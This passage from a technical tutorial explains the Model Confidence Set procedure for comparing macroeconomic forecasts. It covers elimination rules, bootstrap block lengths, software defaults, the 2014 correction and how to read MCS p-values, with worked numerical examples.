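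The stronger guarantee can make inferior methods harder to remove. Kim and Ramdas simulated one best method and 99 slightly worse ones, with 1,000 independent observations. The MCS procedure removed a particular inferior method in less than 1% of the simulations. Their own procedure, which has the weaker guarantee, removed it in 22% to 50% of them, depending on how correlated the losses were.

All these guarantees hold as n grows large, but macroeconomic evaluation periods are often short. If the data contain little information, the test may fail to reject while many inferior methods remain, and the MCS will be large. Hansen and colleagues see this as a strength, because a large set correctly reflects that the data can't separate the methods. More months help, but detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many.

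The guarantees also assume that the researcher fixes the evaluation period in advance and runs the procedure once. Errors accumulate if the researcher reruns it whenever a new outcome arrives. Arnold and colleagues tried this with 49 simulated forecasters over 1,000 periods, setting α at 10% and not letting a removed forecaster return. The best forecaster stayed in the set in only about 80% of the simulations. Their sequential version, designed for repeated use, kept the best forecaster in every simulation, but its sets were larger.

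### Removing the right method

The elimination rule almost never removes a best method while inferior ones remain if the evaluation period is long, but it can if the period is short. To limit this risk, Hansen and colleagues require coherency between the test and the elimination rule, meaning that a rejection must be evidence against the particular method the rule removes. They compare the problem to a murder case, where it is easier to establish that there was a murder than to identify the murderer.

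Suppose methods A and B are tied for best with an expected squared error of 1.00, and C has 1.10. C's forecasts resemble A's, so the difference between their MSFEs has a standard error of only 0.02. B's forecasts are much less like the other two, so the difference between its MSFE and either of theirs has a standard error of about 0.20. The t-statistic for C against A is around 5, so the test nearly always rejects.

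Now suppose the researcher removes the method with the highest MSFE. B's MSFE is higher than C's by chance in about 31% of evaluation periods, so the procedure would remove B in the first round that often, although α is 10%. This rule still satisfies the assumptions of the main theorem, because B's MSFE converges as n grows. But the probability of removing B is still 16% with four times as many months, and falls to 2% only with sixteen times as many.

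A coherent rule for the range statistic removes the method with the largest t-statistic against any rival. That is nearly always C, because its t-statistic against A caused the rejection. Formally, coherency requires that

P(the test rejects and the rule picks a best method) ≤ P₀(the test rejects)

Here P is the actual probability, and P₀ is the probability when every loss differential is shifted to have an expected value of zero. In the example with the highest-MSFE rule, the left side is about 0.31 and the right side about 0.10, so the rule is not coherent.

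The t-statistic rule is coherent because a best method never has a higher expected loss than another method, so it can have a large positive t-statistic only by chance. This is no more likely than it would be if all the methods were equally good, and the test limits the probability in that case to α.

Coherency sometimes rules out the most powerful test. One alternative test combines all the differences between methods into a single statistic, as an F-test does for the coefficients of a regression. An F-test can reject the hypothesis that all the coefficients are zero even when no single coefficient is significant. Similarly, many small differences can make the combined statistic large without showing that any one method is inferior.

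Researchers can still use such a test if they add a safeguard called closed testing. Before removing a method, they must reject equal predictive ability in every group that includes it. With 20 candidates, this can take up to 524,287 tests for a single method, one for each group of two or more that includes it.

The elimination rule must also match the test when the procedure is coded. For another common statistic, which compares each method with the average of the group, Bernardi and Catania print an elimination rule that divides a method's excess loss by its variance. The test statistic divides by the standard error, which is the square root of the variance. Suppose one method has an excess loss of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and another has 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. Their t-statistics are 3 and 2, but dividing by the variance gives 30 and 200, so the printed rule would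 remove the second method although the first has the larger t-statistic. Code based on this formula needs the missing square root.

### A gap in the proofs

Hansen and colleagues also state a theorem that holds for evaluation periods of any length. If, for every group of candidates, the probability that the test rejects and a best method is picked for removal is at most α, then the MCS contains the whole best set with a probability of at least 1 − α.

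Kim and Ramdas describe a gap in the proofs of both theorems and credit the statistician Johanna Ziegel with pointing it out. The assumptions cover groups chosen in advance, but the groups that arise during the procedure depend on the data. Kim and Ramdas conclude that the proofs need stronger assumptions, which may not hold in practice.

If the number of candidates is fixed, a short argument completes the proof of the main theorem. The number of possible groups is then also fixed; twenty methods, for example, form about a million. In each group that contains the best set and at least one inferior method, the probability of a wrong step tends to zero as n grows, and so does the sum of these probabilities over all such groups. The procedure therefore reaches the best set without a mistake with a probability tending to 1. The best set does not depend on the data, so the original assumption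 applies to the test of that set, and the probability of a false rejection is at most α.

This argument does not establish the theorem for small n. Suppose A is the best method and C and D are inferior. Depending on the data, the second round compares A with C or A with D. The assumption limits the probability of wrongly removing A to α in each of three groups: all three methods, A with C, and A with D. But these mistakes can happen in different samples, so the assumption alone allows a total probability of wrongly removing A of up to 3α, or 30% when α is 10%. Simulations are therefore needed to show how close coverage comes to 90% in a short evaluation period.

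Kim and Ramdas propose replacements that cover the whole best set. The simplest applies their own test to each method at level α/m. However, they developed their theory for independent observations, and the errors of overlapping monthly forecasts are not independent.

### From test p-values to MCS p-values

An asterisk shows only whether a method is in the set at one level of α, whereas an MCS p-value lets readers choose the level. To compute these p-values, the researcher ignores the stopping rule and keeps removing methods until one is left, recording the p-value of each test. The order of removal does not depend on α, so one run is enough for every level.

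A method's MCS p-value is the largest test p-value up to and including the round in which the method leaves. The last method gets 1.00 by convention, because it must be as good as itself. Hansen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the figures in the first three columns below. The other columns show which methods are in the set at three levels.

| Order of removal | Test p-value | MCS p-value | In at 5% | In at 10% | In at 25% |
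|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | No | No |
| 2nd | 0.04 | 0.04 | No | No | No |
| 3rd | 0.02 | 0.04 | No | No | No |
| 4th | 0.03 | 0.04 | No | No | No |
| 5th | 0.07 | 0.07 | Yes | No | No |
| 6th | 0.04 | 0.07 | Yes | No | No |
| 7th | 0.11 | 0.11 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8th | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Last | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The calculation uses a running maximum because the procedure stops at the first test that does not reject. The sixth method's own test has a p-value of 0.04, but at the 5% level the procedure stops at the fifth test, whose p-value is 0.07. The sixth method therefore stays in the confidence set, and its MCS p-value is 0.07. Similarly, the third method's test has a p-value of 0.02, but the method stays in the set at the 3% level because the procedure stops at the second test.

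With this definition, a method is in the MCS at level α exactly when its MCS p-value is at least α. The procedure removes the first four methods at the 5% level, the first six at 10% and the first seven at 25%. The eighth method stays in the set at 25% because its p-value equals the threshold. A higher α gives a smaller set with lower nominal coverage, which is 95%, 90% and 75% for these three levels.

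In the one-month example, the MCS p-values are 0.01 for the no-change forecast, 0.06 for the autoregression, 0.41 for the factor model and 1.00 for the random forest. At the 5% level, the autoregression would also have had an asterisk. If the researcher later adds a fifth method, all of these p-values may change because the first test involves every candidate, so the researcher has to rerun the whole procedure.

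Some papers omit small MCS p-values. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) sets α at 10% and prints a dash for any p-value below 0.10. Readers can work out the smaller set at 25%, but not the larger one at 5%, because a dash could stand for 0.09 or 0.01. The paper keeps a model in the set only if its p-value is greater than α, while Hansen and colleagues also keep a model whose p-value equals α. A bootstrap p-value can equal α exactly because it is a share of a finite number of resamples, such as 100 out of 1,000.

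## Running the procedure on monthly data: the choices and their effects

Two researchers with the same forecasts can end up with different model confidence sets because they have to choose a test statistic, a way of resampling the months, a block length, an estimation window and a level. Software uses defaults for any settings they don't specify, and some of these defaults are unsuitable for forecasts twelve months ahead.

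### The range statistic and the maximum statistic

Hansen and colleagues offer two test statistics that can be computed from t-statistics alone. One is the range statistic, the largest |t(ij)| among all pairs of methods still in the comparison. If the test rejects, the researcher removes the worse method in the pair with that largest value.

The maximum statistic compares each method with the average of the group:

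t(i) = (MSFE of method i − average MSFE of the remaining methods) ÷ standard error of that difference

T(max) = largest t(i)

Here the researcher removes the method with the largest t(i). Both combinations of test and elimination rule are coherent, meaning that a rejection is evidence against the method that the rule removes.

The range and maximum statistics can give very different results when some forecasts are nearly identical. In the earlier example, methods A and B were tied for best with an expected squared error of 1.00, and C had 1.10. C's forecasts resembled A's, so the difference between their MSFEs had a standard error of 0.02, compared with 0.20 for any difference involving B. If the MSFEs equal their expected values, the range statistic is 0.10 ÷ 0.02, or 5, and the procedure eliminates C. The maximum statistic compares C's MSFE with the average of all three, which is 1.033.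 C exceeds this average by 0.067, but the average includes B's noisy losses, which raise the standard error of the excess to 0.067 as well. The maximum statistic is therefore about 1, and the procedure keeps all three methods.

The maximum statistic does better than the range statistic when a single method is bad and the rest are alike. Suppose ten methods have equally noisy and equally correlated losses, and nine are equally good. The tenth method's t-statistic against the average is about a third larger than its t-statistic against a typical rival, because averaging removes much of the rivals' noise. The maximum statistic also has a lower critical value at the 10% level, about 2.3 compared with 2.9 for the range statistic, because it is taken over ten t-statistics instead of 45 pairs. If the ten expected losses are instead evenly spaced, the worst method is twice as far from the best as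 from the average. Its t-statistic against the best is then about a third larger than against the average, which is enough to make up for the range statistic's higher critical value.

Sets of candidate macroeconomic models often contain many variants of the same model, which is a reason to use the range statistic. Hansen, Lunde and Nason, who introduced the procedure, also recommend this statistic, but they did so only after a student found a mistake in their results.

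### The 2014 correction

Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) report in *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"* that a programming error affected the first set of simulations (section 5.1) and the application to US inflation forecasts (section 6.1) in their 2011 paper. The 2011 paper describes the maximum statistic, but the program calculated the minimum, the most negative t(i), and combined it with the elimination rule for the maximum.

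The minimum statistic is a valid test of equal predictive ability, because the methods cannot all be equally good if one is significantly better than the average. But rejecting equal predictive ability doesn't show which method is inferior. Suppose five methods have t-statistics of −4.0, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The test rejects because the first method is clearly better than average, and the rule then removes the fifth method, whose t-statistic is only 1.1. A method that is truly tied for best could easily get that value by chance.

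The combination is therefore not coherent, except in special cases such as a comparison of two methods, where the two t-statistics are equal and opposite, so the minimum and the maximum carry the same information. Outside such cases, the set can miss members of the best set too often in short evaluation periods, as happened in some of the authors' simulations. The authors advise against using the combination. They credit Niels Aka, a master's student at the University of Regensburg, with discovering the problem while trying to replicate the simulations.

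The error did not affect the theory. Nor did it affect the paper's other simulations or its application to interest-rate rules, which used the range statistic. Hansen and colleagues re-ran the affected parts with both coherent versions. The maximum statistic was conservative and gave relatively large sets, while the range statistic gave smaller sets with proper coverage. Hansen and colleagues now recommend the range statistic.

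More than a decade later, the maximum statistic is still the default in a widely used R package. *Package {MCS}* (Catania, 2026) documents the October 2026 version, in which users have to select the range statistic themselves. Researchers who say only that they used this package with its default settings have therefore used the maximum statistic. Their sets may be larger than necessary, so a benchmark's survival is weaker evidence of its quality than it would be with the range statistic.

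### Resampling the months

The critical values above hold only for equally noisy and equally correlated losses. For real data, they depend on how the methods' losses move together, so researchers estimate them with a block bootstrap. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2010), in *Appendix*, the paper's supplement, give the steps for the maximum statistic. For the range statistic they become:

1. Pick a starting month at random and take a block of l consecutive months. Repeat until there are n months. If a block runs past the last month, continue from the first.
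2. Make B such lists of months and save them. Use the same lists for every method and in every round.
3. For each list b and method i, calculate the average loss over the listed months and subtract the method's actual MSFE. Call the result z(b,i).
4. For each pair, average (z(b,i) − z(b,j))² over all lists. The square root is the standard error for that pair.
5. Calculate the range statistic from the actual losses. For each list, calculate its bootstrap counterpart, the largest |z(b,i) − z(b,j)| ÷ standard error.
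6. The p-value is the share of lists whose bootstrap statistic is at least as large as the actual one.
7. If the p-value is below α, remove a method and return to step 5 with the others.

For example, in the six imaginary months in the first section, the no-change forecast's average loss exceeded the autoregression's by 0.58. With a block length of 2, each list has three blocks. If the blocks start in March, June and January, the list is March, April, June, January, January and February. The loss differentials for these months average 0.71, and subtracting 0.58 leaves 0.13. Of the 216 possible lists, 23 give a result at least as far from zero as 0.58, so the p-value is 0.11.

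With a block length of 1, there are 46,656 possible lists, of which 13,099 are at least as extreme, and the p-value is 0.28. The difference arises because March's differential of −1.25 comes just before April's 3.00. These extremes partly offset each other in a two-month block that contains both months, so the means vary less from list to list, and the standard error falls from 0.53 to 0.37. Six months are far too few to tell whether this pattern is real.

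The subtraction in step 3 imposes the hypothesis that the methods are equally good. Without the subtraction, the bootstrap means would vary around the observed difference of 0.58 instead of zero. About half would exceed that difference, however large it was, so the test would almost never reject.

Using the same months for every method preserves the correlation between their losses. If two methods' losses have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, resampling them separately would make the variance of the difference ten times too large. Reusing the lists in later rounds also keeps the p-values from changing merely because the program drew new months.

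The supplement reverses the inequality in step 6, so it counts the lists whose bootstrap statistic is smaller than the actual one. A difference that exceeds 998 of 1,000 bootstrap values would then have a p-value of 0.998 instead of 0.002. Section 3.2.3 of the main paper has the correct version. Users can check their code by adding a deliberately terrible forecast to the candidate set, which correct code should remove immediately.

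The number of lists, B, affects only the precision of the estimated p-value. If the exact p-value is 0.10, the estimate has a standard error of 0.03 with 100 lists, 0.01 with 1,000 and 0.004 with 5,000. With 100 lists, a method near the threshold could therefore be in the set in one run and out of it in the next.

### Why blocks should lengthen with the horizon

A block has to be long enough to preserve the correlation between nearby months, and forecasts made several months ahead create such correlation even when they are optimal. Consider again the autoregression x(t+1) = φ · x(t) + shock, and let ε(t) be the shock in month t. The optimal forecast made in month t for month t+h misses the outcome by

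ε(t+h) + φ · ε(t+h−1) + … + φ^(h−1) · ε(t+1)

The error of an optimal h-month forecast made in month t is the combined effect of the h shocks from month t+1 to month t+h. The error of the forecast made a month later combines the shocks from month t+2 to month t+h+1, so the two errors have h − 1 shocks in common. Errors k months apart share h − k shocks, and none once k reaches h. Optimal h-month errors are therefore correlated up to lag h − 1. One-month errors are uncorrelated, and twelve-month errors are correlated up to lag 11.

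If inflation is a random walk (φ = 1), the correlation between h-month forecast errors k months apart is (h − k)/h. For twelve-month forecasts, this is 0.92 for neighbouring months and 0.50 for errors six months apart. With normally distributed shocks, the correlations between squared errors are the squares of these figures, 0.84 and 0.25. If the loss differentials follow the same pattern, the variance of their mean is eight times what it would be without correlation. A sample of 240 months then estimates the mean about as precisely as 30 independent months would, and ignoring the overlap gives a standard error just over a third of the correct size.

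The block bootstrap captures only part of this correlation, because months on either side of a join between blocks are independent. With blocks of length l, it in effect multiplies the correlation at lag k by 1 − k/l and omits lags of l or more. The table below gives the bootstrap standard error as a percentage of the correct one for a long evaluation period, with correlations as in the random-walk example.

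| Block length | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 69% | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 100% | 89% | 74% | 57% |
| 6 | 100% | 95% | 87% | 73% |
| 12 | 100% | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| 24 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

A block as long as the horizon gives 87% to 89% of the correct standard error, and a block twice as long gives about 94%. A single block length for all horizons is therefore hard to justify. With a block length of 3, for example, the test increasingly rejects too often as the horizon lengthens, so the twelve-month set will tend to be too small.

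In practice, loss differentials can be correlated for longer than h − 1 months. The difference between two squared errors equals the gap between the two forecasts multiplied by the sum of the two errors. That gap may persist for years if, for example, one method adapts slowly to a change in average inflation. Volatile months also tend to cluster. So even one-month forecasts may need blocks of several months.

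Longer blocks make the estimated standard error very uncertain, because an evaluation period of 153 months contains only about six blocks of 24 months. Hansen and colleagues note that the best length depends on the persistence of the loss differentials, which is hard to estimate precisely. They suggest trying several lengths and checking that the result does not depend on which one is used. If the p-values keep rising as the blocks lengthen, the shorter blocks were probably too short.

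For their own forecasts a year ahead, they used blocks of 12 months and repeated the analysis with 6 and 9. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a method near the threshold could still move in or out. One p-value, for the forecast that repeats last year's inflation rate, was 0.077 with blocks of 6 months, 0.174 with 9 and 0.109 with 12. At the 10% level, this forecast is therefore out of the set with the shortest blocks and in it with the other two. (These p-values come from the faulty program, but they still show how much the block length alone can matter.)

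### Short evaluation periods

Even with a sensible block length, tests on short samples tend to reject too often, because the estimated standard error is imprecise and usually too small. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction for the Diebold–Mariano test. The researcher multiplies the t-statistic by the square root of

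(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) ÷ n

and takes the critical value from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For twelve-month forecasts, the multiplier is 0.81 with 60 months and 0.95 with 240. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, take a different approach. They derive larger critical values that allow for the uncertainty in the estimated standard error.

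Both corrections are for comparing two methods, and the usual bootstrap for the MCS includes neither. In step 5 above, every bootstrap statistic is divided by the same standard error as the actual statistic, so the bootstrap reflects chance variation in the mean differences but not uncertainty about the standard error. Five years of twelve-month forecasts contain only five non-overlapping forecast periods, so a small MCS based on them deserves suspicion.

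### Software defaults

Default settings differ widely among four common programs: Catania's package, the Python library arch, the function Ghalanos wrote for the R package rugarch, and Aptech's *mcsTest* for the statistical language GAUSS.

| Program | Statistic | Level | Resamples | Block length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catania (R) | Maximum | 15% | 1,000 | Automatic, at least 3 |
| arch (Python) | Range | Chosen by user | 1,000 | Square root of n |
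| Ghalanos (R) | Range and one other | Chosen by user | 100 | 1 |
| Aptech (GAUSS) | Not listed as an option | 15% | 5,000 | Automatic |

The block length of 1 in rugarch ignores correlation over time. The top row of the table above uses this length, and its standard error at twelve months is about a third of what it should be.

By default, the arch library sets the block length to the square root of the number of observations. For 153 months this is about 12, which would be reasonable for twelve-month forecasts, but for 60 months it is about 8. The default is also the same at every forecast horizon. The library's documentation advises users to choose a length that suits their data.

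Catania's automatic rule fits autoregressions to the loss differentials of every pair and sets the block length to the largest number of statistically significant coefficients. Bernardi and Catania described a similar rule for the package's first version. The automatic rule can make the blocks too short because it counts coefficients rather than months. If the only significant coefficients are those for one and twelve months earlier, the count is 2, and the program uses its minimum block length of 3. Entering a length by hand is safer for twelve-month forecasts.

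Even that did not work in an earlier version of the package, because the code recalculated the block length in every round and overwrote any value the user had supplied. Some researchers may therefore have reported a block length that the program never applied.

The programs also form blocks differently. The supplement's blocks wrap around from the last month to the first. By default, arch uses the stationary bootstrap, which varies the block length at random. Catania's package uses fixed blocks that do not wrap, so it draws months near either end of the evaluation period too rarely. With 153 months and blocks of 12, there are 142 possible blocks. A month in the middle belongs to twelve of them, but the first and last months to only one each. arch's *Time-series Bootstraps* advises against such blocks for this reason. The problem is most serious when an evaluation period ends with unusual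 months, such as those during a surge in inflation.

### Expanding windows and nested models

No block length helps if the loss differentials violate the bootstrap's assumptions. Hansen and colleagues assume that these differentials are stationary, have a positive variance and become nearly independent as the months between them increase.

With an expanding estimation window, the loss differentials are not stationary, because the coefficient estimates become more precise over time. As a rough rule, estimating k coefficients on w months of data raises the MSFE by a fraction k/w. For a model with 20 coefficients, this increase falls from 17% with 120 months of data to 4% with 480. For a model with two coefficients, it falls only from 1.7% to 0.4%. The large model's forecasts therefore improve relative to the small model's during the evaluation period, even if the economy never changes.

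With a rolling window, every forecast uses the same number of months, so estimation error does not shrink. For this reason, Hansen and colleagues used rolling windows for their main inflation results. They also ran the procedure with expanding windows, which their assumptions do not justify, and described the results as very similar. But in one comparison in the supplement, for the consumer spending deflator in 1970–1983, the 75% set contained nine forecasts with rolling windows and only one with expanding windows. The violated assumption may not be the cause, because the two schemes produce different forecasts. Both sets also predate the correction. Still, the choice of window needs reporting. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, whose tables appear earlier, used expanding windows, so the standard theory does not fully support their confidence sets either.

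Nested models create another difficulty. A model is nested in a larger one if setting some of the larger model's coefficients to zero produces the smaller model. For example, an autoregression is nested in the same autoregression with unemployment added. If unemployment has no predictive value, its estimated coefficient approaches zero as the estimation sample grows, and the two forecasts converge. The loss differential and its variance then both approach zero. This makes the t-statistic a ratio of two shrinking quantities, which may not follow the normal distribution even in a large sample.

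*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) avoids this by comparing forecasting methods instead of models. A method includes the estimation procedure and window length. If the window stays at 120 months, the estimated coefficient on unemployment always contains some error, so the two forecasts never become identical and the variance of the differential stays positive.

This also changes the hypothesis, because the comparison includes estimation error. With a 120-month window, adding one useless predictor raises the MSFE by about 0.8%. If a weak but genuine predictor reduces the MSFE by less than that, the autoregression without it is the better method at this window length. The comparison therefore suits someone choosing a forecasting method, while a researcher who wants to know whether unemployment helps to predict inflation at all needs a test designed for nested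 models. The result applies only to the chosen window, and a method with many coefficients might do better with a longer one.

Another option, mentioned by Hansen and colleagues, is to estimate the coefficients once, before the evaluation period, and compare the forecasts given those estimates. The precision of the estimates then doesn't change, but after 20 years the coefficients may be badly out of date.

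It can also be unclear whether two models will produce the same forecasts in the limit. Suppose one predicts inflation from its past values and unemployment, and the other from its past values and oil prices. The models overlap, but neither is nested in the other. They reduce to the same autoregression if neither unemployment nor oil prices matter, and remain different otherwise. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive ability tests with possibly overlapping models*, developed a test that works in both cases. They add a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic. This disturbance keeps the statistic well behaved when the forecasts coincide and becomes negligible when they do not. They also extend the idea to testing several models against a benchmark, but this does not by itself produce an MCS.

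The warning sign in a table is two rows with almost identical ratios at every horizon. For instance, a penalised regression that sets all its extra coefficients to zero in most months will usually repeat the autoregression's forecast. The few months in which the two forecasts differ then determine the t-statistic, so the researcher should look at those months before trusting the result. If the two series of losses are exactly the same, Catania's program gives the pair a t-statistic of zero, and neither method can eliminate the other.

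### Level and number of candidates

Hansen and colleagues mark the 10% and 25% levels in their tables. The 25% level gives smaller sets, but up to one in four of them may miss a member of the best set. Researchers can justify this when they want a short list for further testing, but 10% is safer for claiming that a method is inferior. Two of the programs above default to 15%, which would exclude a method with an MCS p-value of 0.12 that the 10% level would keep. Reporting the p-values makes the choice of level less important, and fixing the level in advance prevents researchers from choosing one that removes an inconvenient benchmark.

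Adding candidates makes inferior methods harder to remove, because the largest of many t-statistics tends to be large even when all the methods are equally good. With equally noisy and equally correlated losses, the range statistic's critical value at the 10% level is about 2.3 for four methods and 3.3 for twenty. A researcher who adds sixteen minor variants of existing models may therefore find a mediocre benchmark back in the set. But leaving out poor performers after seeing their results is worse, because the p-values no longer account for the whole search.

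Very large candidate sets also take a lot of computing. At each round, the standard procedure searches all the remaining pairs for the largest t-statistic, in the actual data and in every resample. With M methods, computing time grows as M³ and memory as M². *Large-scale model comparison with fast model confidence sets* (Barde, 2025) presents an algorithm that instead starts with two methods and adds the others one at a time. Each step requires only the comparisons between the new method and those already present, so time grows as M² and memory as M.

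Barde had to stop testing the standard procedure at 928 methods, when it needed 20.1 gigabytes of memory, but he applied the new algorithm to 4,800 models of financial volatility. The new algorithm works only with the range statistic, because with the maximum statistic each added method changes the group average and therefore every t-statistic.

The algorithm has a two-pass and a one-pass version. The two-pass version ranks all the methods and then calculates the p-values. In simulations with 30 and 250 observations, it always gave a set of the same size as the standard procedure. The one-pass version does both steps together, so other researchers can add methods later without starting again, but some of its p-values are approximations. Its set differed in size from the two-pass version's in 14.5% of simulations with 30 observations and 7.2% of those with 250.

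An implementation of the algorithm should keep methods with a p-value of at least α. The paper's formula for membership mistakenly keeps those with a p-value below 1 − α, which at the 10% level would exclude the last surviving method, whose p-value is 1.00.

Few macroeconomic papers need this speed. Barde reviewed the 200 most cited papers that use the MCS and found a median of 11 candidates. The standard procedure is fast enough at that size for researchers to repeat it with several block lengths.

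### Settings to report

A reader can reproduce a confidence set from the saved losses if the paper gives the following details:

- the loss function, and the exact target at each horizon
- the evaluation period, and n at each horizon
- every method in the candidate set, including any that the table omits
- the test statistic and its elimination rule
- the type of bootstrap, the number of resamples and the random seed
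- the block length at each horizon, with results for at least one alternative
- the type and length of the estimation window, and which models are nested
- the level, fixed in advance, and the MCS p-values
- the software and its version number

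## What it means for a method to be inside or outside the set

An asterisk in the table means only that the evaluation period did not provide enough evidence to remove the method from the set. A missing asterisk is evidence that the method has a higher expected loss than at least one other candidate. The best methods should be among those with asterisks, but many inferior ones may be too.

The methods that remain in the set are therefore not necessarily equally accurate. The procedure may have stopped because they are, or because there are too few months to tell them apart.

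An MCS p-value is also not the probability that a method is the best. In the one-month example, the four p-values were 0.01, 0.06, 0.41 and 1.00, which add up to 1.48, whereas probabilities of being the best would add up to 1. The random forest's p-value is 1.00 by convention, not because it is certain to be the best. Hansen and colleagues compare this mistake to reading an ordinary p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. To get a probability for each method, a researcher would need a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior probability for every candidate.

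A method without an asterisk is probably worse than some other candidate, but it may be no worse than most of the methods in the set, and the difference may be too small to matter.

### A worse ratio with an asterisk

Suppose methods A, B and C have average losses of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.20. These are also their relative MSFEs when A is the benchmark.

| Pair | Difference in average loss | Standard error | t-statistic | 90% interval |
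|---|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.50 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| C − A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.33 | −0.05 to 0.45 |
| C − B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 | −0.10 to 0.40 |

Assume that the 10% critical value for the three-way test is 2.1. The range statistic is 2.5, so the test rejects, and the procedure removes B, the worse method in the pair with the largest t-statistic. The t-statistic for the remaining pair, A and C, is 1.33, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.18, so both stay at the 10% level. The table column for A, B and C would read 1.00\*, 1.05 and 1.20\*, with an asterisk for C, which is 20% worse than A, but none for B, which is only 5% worse. At the 25% level, the procedure also removes C, because 0.18 is below 0.25.

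The reason is the correlation between the methods' losses. If two average losses each have a standard error of s and their correlation is ρ, then

standard error of the difference = s × √(2(1 − ρ))

Let s be 0.15 for all three methods, about what 90 months of uncorrelated, normally distributed errors would give. The table's standard error of 0.15 for C against A then implies a correlation of 0.5 between their losses, and the standard error of 0.02 for B against A implies a correlation of 0.99. B might be A's model with one useless predictor added, so that the two make nearly the same errors every month and B's are usually a little larger. A small but regular difference is easy to detect. C is much better than A in some months and much worse in others, so its higher average loss could be due to chance.

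The intervals are more informative than the asterisks here. B is almost certainly worse than A, but by at most 8%, or 4% in RMSFE. C could be anywhere from 5% better than A to 45% worse. A forecaster would therefore gain little by switching from B to A, but might gain a lot by switching from C.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. One comparison in the supplement by Hansen and colleagues covers rolling-window forecasts of the consumer spending deflator for 1984–1996. The best forecast repeats last year's rate. The Phillips curve's MSFE is 71% higher, but its MCS p-value is 0.42, so it is in even the 75% set. Five forecasts based on money-supply data have MSFEs only 47% to 55% higher than the best, yet all five are outside the 90% set. These p-values predate the 2014 correction, but the error was not in the elimination rule, so the order of removal is still a fair illustration.

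### Similar methods or too little data

A set may contain nearly every candidate because the methods are about equally accurate, or because the differences between them are estimated too imprecisely to rule any out. Suppose four methods have ratios between 0.99 and 1.01, and the differences between them have standard errors of 0.01. All four may stay in the set, and the choice between them hardly matters. If the ratios instead run from 0.90 to 1.10 and the standard errors are 0.15, all four may again stay in the set, but one method could easily be 30% better than another. The asterisks are identical in both cases, so a table should also report standard errors or intervals, at least for each method's difference from the one with the lowest MSFE.

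A simulation experiment in Hansen and colleagues' supplement gives an idea of how much data the procedure needs. The programming error did not affect this experiment, which compares regressions by how well they fit the data rather than by their forecasts. One regression omits a useful predictor, and the reported likelihoods imply that this raises its error variance by about 11%. This regression was in the 90% set in 97% of simulations with 50 observations, 86% with 100, and only 0.2% with 500.

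Barde ran larger simulations, also with the range statistic, using 250 observations and between 500 and 2,000 candidates. Ten methods tied for best, and the expected losses of the others rose in equal steps. The next table shows results for 500 candidates. The worst method's expected loss was 0.3 standard deviations above the best in the "narrow" rows and 2.5 in the "wide" rows.

| Correlation between losses | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
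|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: share of candidates in the 90% set | 82% | 59% | 42% | 19% |
| Narrow: coverage | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Wide: share of candidates in the 90% set | 11% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Wide: coverage | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 93.7% |

Coverage was at least 93.7% in all of Barde's simulations, including those with 2,000 candidates. This agrees with Hansen and colleagues' finding, after their 2014 correction, that the range statistic has proper coverage.

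The size of the set varied far more. In the narrow case with uncorrelated losses, about 400 of the 490 inferior methods survived. In all eight cases, the set kept roughly every method within two to three standard errors of the best. If forecast errors are normally distributed and the losses are uncorrelated, this means the procedure removes a method only when its MSFE is about a third higher than the best. If the losses have a correlation of 0.95, an MSFE 6% to 8% higher is enough. The levels of Barde's simulated losses were not correlated from month to month, so the results are a better guide to one-month forecasts than to overlapping twelve-month ones.

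A large set can still be informative if its members have something in common. Hansen and colleagues compared 25 regressions for the US federal funds rate from 1979 to 2006. One used only the previous quarter's interest rate, and the other 24 were versions of the Taylor rule, which relates the interest rate to inflation and economic activity. The set contained both the simple regression and many of the Taylor rules, so the comparison did not establish which of these was better. But every regression in the set included the previous quarter's interest rate, which is good evidence that this variable matters.

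Barde interpreted the set from his 4,800 volatility models in the same way. The candidates combined 12 measures of past volatility with many specifications. For one-day forecasts in a calm period, 303 models remained in the set. All of them let the correlations between stock markets change over time and respond differently to good and bad news, although only a quarter of the candidates had both features. All 12 volatility measures appeared in the set, so the choice of measure seemed to matter less.

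### The signal-to-noise objection

Aparicio and López de Prado, in *How hard is it to pick the right model?* (2018), tested the procedure on simulated trading strategies, using the range statistic. They argue that it is not robust to multiple testing and is of little use unless the differences between methods are very large compared with the noise. In finance, the usual signal-to-noise measure is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. They remark that Sharpe ratios like those in their simulations are rare in practice. The S&P 500's was about 0.38 between 1996 and 2014, and even the best hedge funds typically have ratios below 2.

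A rough calculation shows how long it can take to distinguish a good strategy from useless ones. Suppose ten strategies have independent and equally volatile returns, and one has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.38 while the other nine have a ratio of zero. The range statistic's 10% critical value for ten methods is about 2.9, and the t-statistic between the good strategy and a useless one grows with the square root of the number of years. The expected t-statistic would take about 116 years to reach 2.9. If the good strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2, it would take about four years.

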